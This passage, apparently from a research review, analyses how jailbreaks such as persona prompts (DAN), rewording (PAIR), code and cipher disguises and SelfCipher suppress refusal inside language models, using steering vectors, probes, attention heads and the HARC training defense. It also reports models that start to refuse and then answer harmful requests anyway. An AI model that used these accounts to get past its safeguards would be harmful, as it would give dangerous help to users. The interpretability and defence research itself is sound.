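They do not establish why the two directions align in the residual stream. Perhaps both partly represent text about breaking rules, which is common in both role-play attacks and harmful requests. The alignment explains why the combined repair failed when they applied it to Mistral's residual stream. Removing the persona also removed much of the refusal they had just added, and the attack succeeded every time.

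The measuring site can't explain why the same Llama model gave a negative cosine in Zhong and Li's study, because they also used the residual stream, and the cosine there was negative at every layer they listed. The two studies defined the persona direction differently. Zhong and Li contrasted instructions to answer with instructions to withhold, while Bosco and Srinivasan measured what a role-play prompt adds. For every attack that Bosco and Srinivasan tried on Llama, the cosine in the residual stream was at least +0.52. If both studies found the same refusal direction, two persona directions with cosines of −0.18 and +0.52 to it can have a cosine of at most about 0.75 with each other. Role play therefore doesn't simply push Llama along the compliant direction that removed its refusals, though the two directions could still partly overlap.

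## Do disguised requests and role-play requests fail in the same way inside the model?

A request written in a cipher or as computer code gives the model no character to play. If it gets past refusal by the same internal route as a role-play prompt, a change of persona is probably not essential to either. If the routes differ, a change of persona could still explain role play alone. The findings of two studies that compared several kinds of jailbreak seem to conflict on whether the routes are the same. One found that very different attacks have a common component, and the other found that each kind has its own distinct pattern.

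### Jailbreak vectors

Ball and colleagues applied 25 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests in four chat models: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. For each type that worked often enough, they calculated a jailbreak vector by subtracting the mean activation for the requests without the attack from the mean for the same requests with it. They took the activations from a middle layer at the end of the instruction. The vector for a role-play attack therefore captures what the role-play text adds to a request, much like Bosco and Srinivasan's persona direction.

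The vectors all pointed in partly the same direction. The cosine similarity between them was mostly 0.4–0.6, whereas two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine near zero. The researchers then took 20 successful examples of each attack, so the success rate started at 100%, and subtracted each attack's vector in turn while the model ran. Subtracting any of the vectors cut the average success rate to below 14% in every model, and often to zero, while random vectors of the same length left it at 57–71%. When the researchers instead added a jailbreak vector while the model processed plain harmful requests, it gave harmful answers to 27–93% of them, compared with at most 19% with a random vector.

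These results provide little evidence about true ciphers, because Ball and colleagues left out Base64 and ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. Two milder disguises, which replaced letters with symbols or removed the vowels, worked too rarely to give usable vectors. The successful disguise closest to a cipher split the request into fragments for the model to reassemble. In both Vicuna models, subtracting the vector for this disguise stopped every example of the two main role-play attacks. Subtracting the role-play vectors left at most 5% of split requests working, while subtracting random vectors left 30% and 65%. A mild disguise and a role therefore have something in common inside these models.

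The similarity between disguised and role-play requests inside the model may not explain why they work as jailbreaks. The researchers also made a vector from requests they had only translated into Italian. On Qwen, translation alone got harmful answers to fewer than 1% of requests, yet subtracting its vector cut the average success rate of the other attacks to about 4%. Subtracting a random vector left the rate at 61%. On Vicuna 13B, subtracting the translation vector had a much weaker effect, leaving the rate at 36%.

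Perhaps all of these vectors partly capture the difference between a request and a blunt harmful question in English. Subtracting any of them would then push the model back towards the kind of request it has learned to refuse most reliably. Alternatively, translation may weaken refusal slightly. The researchers scaled all the vectors to the same length before subtracting them, which would have magnified a slight effect.

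### Different routes to a shared last step

Even if the common component does weaken refusal, the attacks could reach that point by different routes. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a shared part s and a private part p, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The cosine between two such vectors is

$$\frac{(s+p_1)\cdot(s+p_2)}{\lVert s+p_1\rVert\,\lVert s+p_2\rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

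This is in the middle of the range that Ball and colleagues found. More generally, if the shared part has length a and each private part has length b, the cosine is a² / (a² + b²), so cosines of 0.4–0.6 would mean that the shared part makes up 40–60% of each vector's squared length.

A numerical example shows how one attack's vector could stop another. Let the first entry of an activation stand for refusal, the second for playing a villain and the third for reading code. A plain harmful request is at (3, 0, 0), and the model refuses whenever the first entry is above 2. Role play adds (−2, 2, 0) and a code disguise adds (−2, 0, 2), so these two vectors have a cosine of 0.5. The role-play request ends up at (1, 2, 0), and the model answers it. Subtracting the disguise vector gives

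$$(1, 2, 0) - (-2, 0, 2) = (3, 2, -2)$$

The first entry is back at 3, so the model refuses, but the second is still 2, so its persona is as villainous as before. Ball and colleagues' results could therefore arise if a role changes the persona and a disguise hides the harm, as long as both reduce refusal.

The vectors for different types of attack do seem to have parts they don't share. In a plot of how each attack changed the activations, prompts of the same type formed clusters, and in the Vicuna models, prompts with evil characters lay close to each other. The unshared parts may also affect whether an attack works. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that append a string to the request. How well a string transferred depended on how strongly it pushed the model away from refusal and on the size of the shifts at right angles to refusal.

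### Three attacks, three signatures

*HARC* distinguishes how these requests fail by measuring harmfulness and refusal separately. In the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly at right angles, so a prompt can be high on one and low on the other. Like Zhao and colleagues, *HARC* measures harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal just before the reply.

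They plotted successful examples of three attacks. DAN, a well-known persona prompt, tells the model to act as an AI without rules. PAIR uses a second model to reword the request until the target model answers it. CodeAttack writes the request as computer code.

| Prompt | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High |
| Persona attack | High | Low |
| Rewording attack | Low | High |
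| Code disguise | Low | Low |
| Harmless request | Low | Low |

The model still represented the request as harmful under the persona attack, as Chowdhury and colleagues found for their role-play prompts. Under the code disguise, it represented the request much as it would a harmless one, as mismatched generalization predicts. The two attacks therefore differ in how the model represents the request, but they look alike just before the reply, when refusal is low in both. This matches the numerical example and means that both studies can be right.

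The rewording attack doesn't fit this pattern, because it succeeded while the refusal direction was active. That result contradicts *HARC*'s general conclusion that successful attacks suppress refusal before the reply begins. Weaker refusal may be the last step for role play and code disguises, but not for every jailbreak.

Differences in method explain more of the apparent conflict. Ball and colleagues reported that effective jailbreaks usually reduce the harmfulness signal, but they measured it at the marker that ends the instruction. Zhao and colleagues found that activations close to that point track refusal. When Ball and colleagues used a harmfulness direction averaged over all the tokens, the reduction was smaller in three of the four models. Part of the reduction they first measured may therefore have been a drop in the refusal signal.

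They also worked in the middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are most alike around layer 12 of 32 and separate only later, so a vector from the middle of a model could easily miss the difference between them. One of their results does resemble the persona signature in *HARC*. On Qwen, a prompt that told the model to play an evil confidant reduced the harmfulness signal less than other attacks did, but it succeeded 97% of the time.

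*HARC* used only one attack of each kind, which is its main weakness. DAN contains many instructions as well as a role, and CodeAttack is only one way to disguise a request. We can't tell whether the signatures come from role play and disguise in general or from these particular prompts.

### Can a probe trained on some attacks predict others?

If all jailbreaks worked through one simple feature, a probe trained to detect it in some attack methods should also work on new ones. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, using five open models and 10,800 attempts from 35 attack methods. Their probes used the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the attempt would succeed. On attack methods included in training, the probes were at least 70% accurate in all five models and over 80% accurate in three, compared with 50%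 for guessing.

The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn and tested the probes on it. The probes' average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and many did worse than guessing. They generalized better only in a Mistral model without explicit safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt, but acknowledge that there might be a universal feature their probes could not detect.

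The probes may have missed a shared mechanism. On Llama-3.1-8B, the median attack method succeeded only 4% of the time and the best one 40%, so a few methods must have produced many of the successes. A probe could do well by recognising those methods but fail on a new one, even if all of them weakened refusal in the same way. In the three-entry example, a probe that learned to detect villains in the second entry would miss the code disguise.

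Still, the probes had learned something that affects whether a model complies. When the researchers pushed a model's activations towards what a probe associated with success, the model complied more often, and it complied less often when they pushed the other way.

### Two signals inside the model

*JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, compares seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models and looks for the attention heads that contribute most to refusing and to answering. In Llama 2 7B, one head mainly promotes words such as "sorry", and another promotes words that typically open an informative answer. The table shows the activity of these two heads, scaled so that the refusal head is at 1 for plain harmful requests and the answering head is at 1 for harmless ones.

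| Prompt | Refusal head | Answering head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Nested stories (DeepInception) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Encrypted request in code (CodeChameleon) | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Automatically varied templates (GPTFuzz) | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Rewording (PAIR) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |

In this model, the fictional setting and the encrypted request had broadly similar effects. Both weakened the refusal head and fully activated the answering head. But in Vicuna 7B, the refusal head was at 0.76 and the answering head at 1.00 for the nested stories, compared with 1.00 and 0.50 for the encrypted request. The effect of an attack therefore depends on the model as well as the kind of attack, which is another reason to be cautious about assigning each kind a single signature.

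He and colleagues summarise their results as a general pattern of weaker refusal and stronger affirmation, but refusal doesn't always weaken. In Llama 2 7B, the rewording attack left the refusal head as active as a plain harmful request did, which agrees with *HARC*. In some successful rewording attacks, the model began with a refusal and then answered anyway, so a measurement taken before the reply can miss the point at which refusal fails.

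He and colleagues also trained probes to tell harmful from harmless prompts. Attacks that the probes scored as more harmless also changed the attention heads more, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. They interpret this as a link between deceiving the model about harm and disrupting its refusals. However, two of their three kinds of probe used a direction that corresponded to words like "Sure" at one end and "cannot" at the other, so these probes may have been measuring readiness to refuse. If so, their scores would naturally correlate with changes in the heads involved in refusal, whatever the model represented about harm.

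### Attacks that carry over to other models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, tried 33 attacks on 20 open models and found that persona-style attacks carried over from one model to another far more often than cipher-based ones. They suggest that natural-language attacks exploit representations many models share, whereas ciphers depend on the quirks of a particular model.

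Angell and colleagues measured how similarly two models represent text by running 10,000 harmless prompts through both and checking how often they placed the same prompts close together. Jailbreaks never transferred poorly between models with very similar representations. The researchers also trained one model to imitate another's harmless answers, which made their representations more alike and jailbreaks transfer better. The imitating model wasn't trained on any of the other's responses to harmful requests, so shared weaknesses don't have to come from shared safety training.

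Persona attacks may have transferred better than ciphers simply because some of the models couldn't read the ciphers. The models ranged from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and a small model may be unable to read a cipher that a large one reads easily. Wei and colleagues had seen this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Base64. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to compare only models that can all answer harmless questions in the same cipher. If persona attacks still transferred better, that would be much stronger evidence that the two kinds of attack work differently.

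### Detecting harm in enciphered text

A direction found using plain text can miss the harm in a coded request, but the model might represent that harm in another way. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) looked for such a representation in versions of Llama-3.1-70B that had learned to use ciphers. The researchers fine-tuned one copy per cipher, first on harmless text to teach the cipher and then on harmful questions and answers written in it. The ciphers included ASCII codes, random letter substitutions and lines of poetry in which one word per line carries the message.

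A linear probe on the models' activations flagged these harmful exchanges with 96.8–100% accuracy, and it reached 99.5% on a kind of cipher absent from its training data. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly, but it did much better once its training data included one family of ciphers. A direction that tracks harm in plain text therefore doesn't reliably track it in ciphers. This is consistent with where the code disguise falls in *HARC*.

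The probe's high accuracy doesn't prove that it detected harm. Its harmful examples came from models fine-tuned to use ciphers, and its harmless ones came from models fine-tuned for ordinary tasks such as answering questions about proteins. A probe that detected only the presence of a cipher would have scored just as well. The probe wasn't tested on harmless enciphered questions given to the same cipher models. If it flagged those too, it would be detecting ciphers rather than harm.

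The researchers also removed the probe's direction from the data, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this about 100 times with almost no loss of accuracy. They take this as evidence that the model represents harm along many directions, but we would expect the same result if the two groups of examples differed in many ways unrelated to harm.

### Recognising harm while writing the answer

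*HARC* also measured harmfulness and refusal during the reply, using new directions calculated from the first 32 tokens of harmful answers, harmless answers and refusals. With the persona and rewording attacks, both signals were about as strong as in other harmful replies. With the code disguise, they were weaker but still distinguishable from those in harmless replies. The researchers conclude that a model can recognise harmful content while writing it, even if it didn't recognise the harm in the request.

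By this stage, the model is processing its own harmful answer, so a high harmfulness signal is not very surprising. The researchers also measured each kind of attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the recovery look stronger than it would at a typical token. The pattern isn't evidence of a changed persona. We might expect it from a villain, who would know the answer is harmful and carry on, but the rewording attack produced the same pattern without assigning a role.

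The finding does suggest a repair. HARC is also the name of a training method that teaches a model to activate both directions on harmful requests. For a harmful prompt, the main part of the penalty is

$$L = \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{refusal}})$$

where each p is the cosine between the activation and the direction, and m is the minimum that training aims for. With m = 0.5, a prompt with a harmfulness cosine of 0.6 and a refusal cosine of 0.1 has a penalty of 0 + 0.4, so training raises the refusal signal and leaves the harmfulness signal alone. The method applies the same penalty during the reply, trains the model on explicit refusals, and discourages changes to its answers on harmless requests.

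The table compares the attack success rates of Llama-3.1-8B in percent before training, after ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, and after HARC.

| Attack | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording (PAIR) | 47.0 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Persuasion | 65.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Nested stories | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Code disguise | 35.0 | 45.5 | 29.0 |
| Average | 43.0 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

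HARC cut the average success rate 4.67-fold, but ordinary fine-tuning achieved most of this reduction. HARC's clearer advantage was that it didn't make the model overcautious. On a test of harmless requests that can look harmful, the model originally refused 10.9%. It refused 3.5% after HARC and 23.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Neither method did much about the code disguise. The researchers explain that HARC can only strengthen a signal that is already present, and the disguised request has almost none along either direction. After training, the persona and rewording prompts had moved close to plain harmful requests on the plane, while the code prompts stayed among the harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same difference. The success rate of the nested stories fell from 63.7% to 1.0%, but that of the code disguise fell only from 41.7% to 34.0%.

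This is better evidence of different routes than the signatures alone, because the same repair worked on one kind of attack and largely failed on the other. However, the researchers tested a fictional setting but not the DAN prompt in this comparison, and they again used only one disguise. HARC did reduce the success rate of the code disguise in Llama-3.1-70B, from 68.8% to 24.2%. Perhaps the larger model represented more of the harm in the code, which would have given the training something to strengthen.

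### Where would a secret-language prompt fall?

SelfCipher's position on the plane could help explain why it works. If it works by changing the model's persona or by getting the model to imitate the unsafe demonstrations, it would lie near the persona attack. If it works through competing objectives, it could also lie there, or it could lie among the plain harmful requests if the instructions outweigh an active refusal signal. None of the three successful attacks in *HARC* lay among the plain harmful requests.

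Mismatched generalization could produce either of two results. If the claim about a code changes how the model interprets the request, both signals should be low, as with the code disguise. If the model interprets the request normally but has not learned to refuse in such an unusual conversation, only the refusal signal should be low. The weakened-signal explanation fits any result with a low refusal signal.

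A low harmfulness reading inside the model would suggest that some kind of disguise explains the failure, rather than persona or imitation. A high harmfulness reading with low refusal would be consistent with nearly every explanation, so researchers would also need to measure a persona direction or test the model's behaviour on unrelated topics.

Nobody appears to have measured SelfCipher in this way. The most similar attack among Ball and colleagues' 25 types presents the request as the model's own shorthand. Their printed example leaves the request in plain English and contains no villain or unsafe demonstrations. This attack succeeded on 11% of requests in Vicuna 13B and 66% in MPT 7B. On MPT, 0% of the shorthand attack's successful examples still worked after subtracting the vector of one main role-play attack, and 10% after subtracting the vector of the other, compared with 55% for a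 random vector. Claiming that a request is in a private shorthand seems to share a component with role play in at least one small, old model, but this could again be a shared last step.

Yuan and colleagues tried replacing the code's name with "English" in the SelfCipher prompt on GPT-4, and the same change would make a good control for measuring the harmfulness and refusal signals directly. Researchers could give an open model both versions of the prompt, with the same demonstrations and request, and record both signals. The claim about a code comes before the request, so it could affect the harmfulness signal as well as the refusal signal. Researchers would first need to find an open model in which the change of name matters, because Yuan and colleagues reported this test only for GPT-4.
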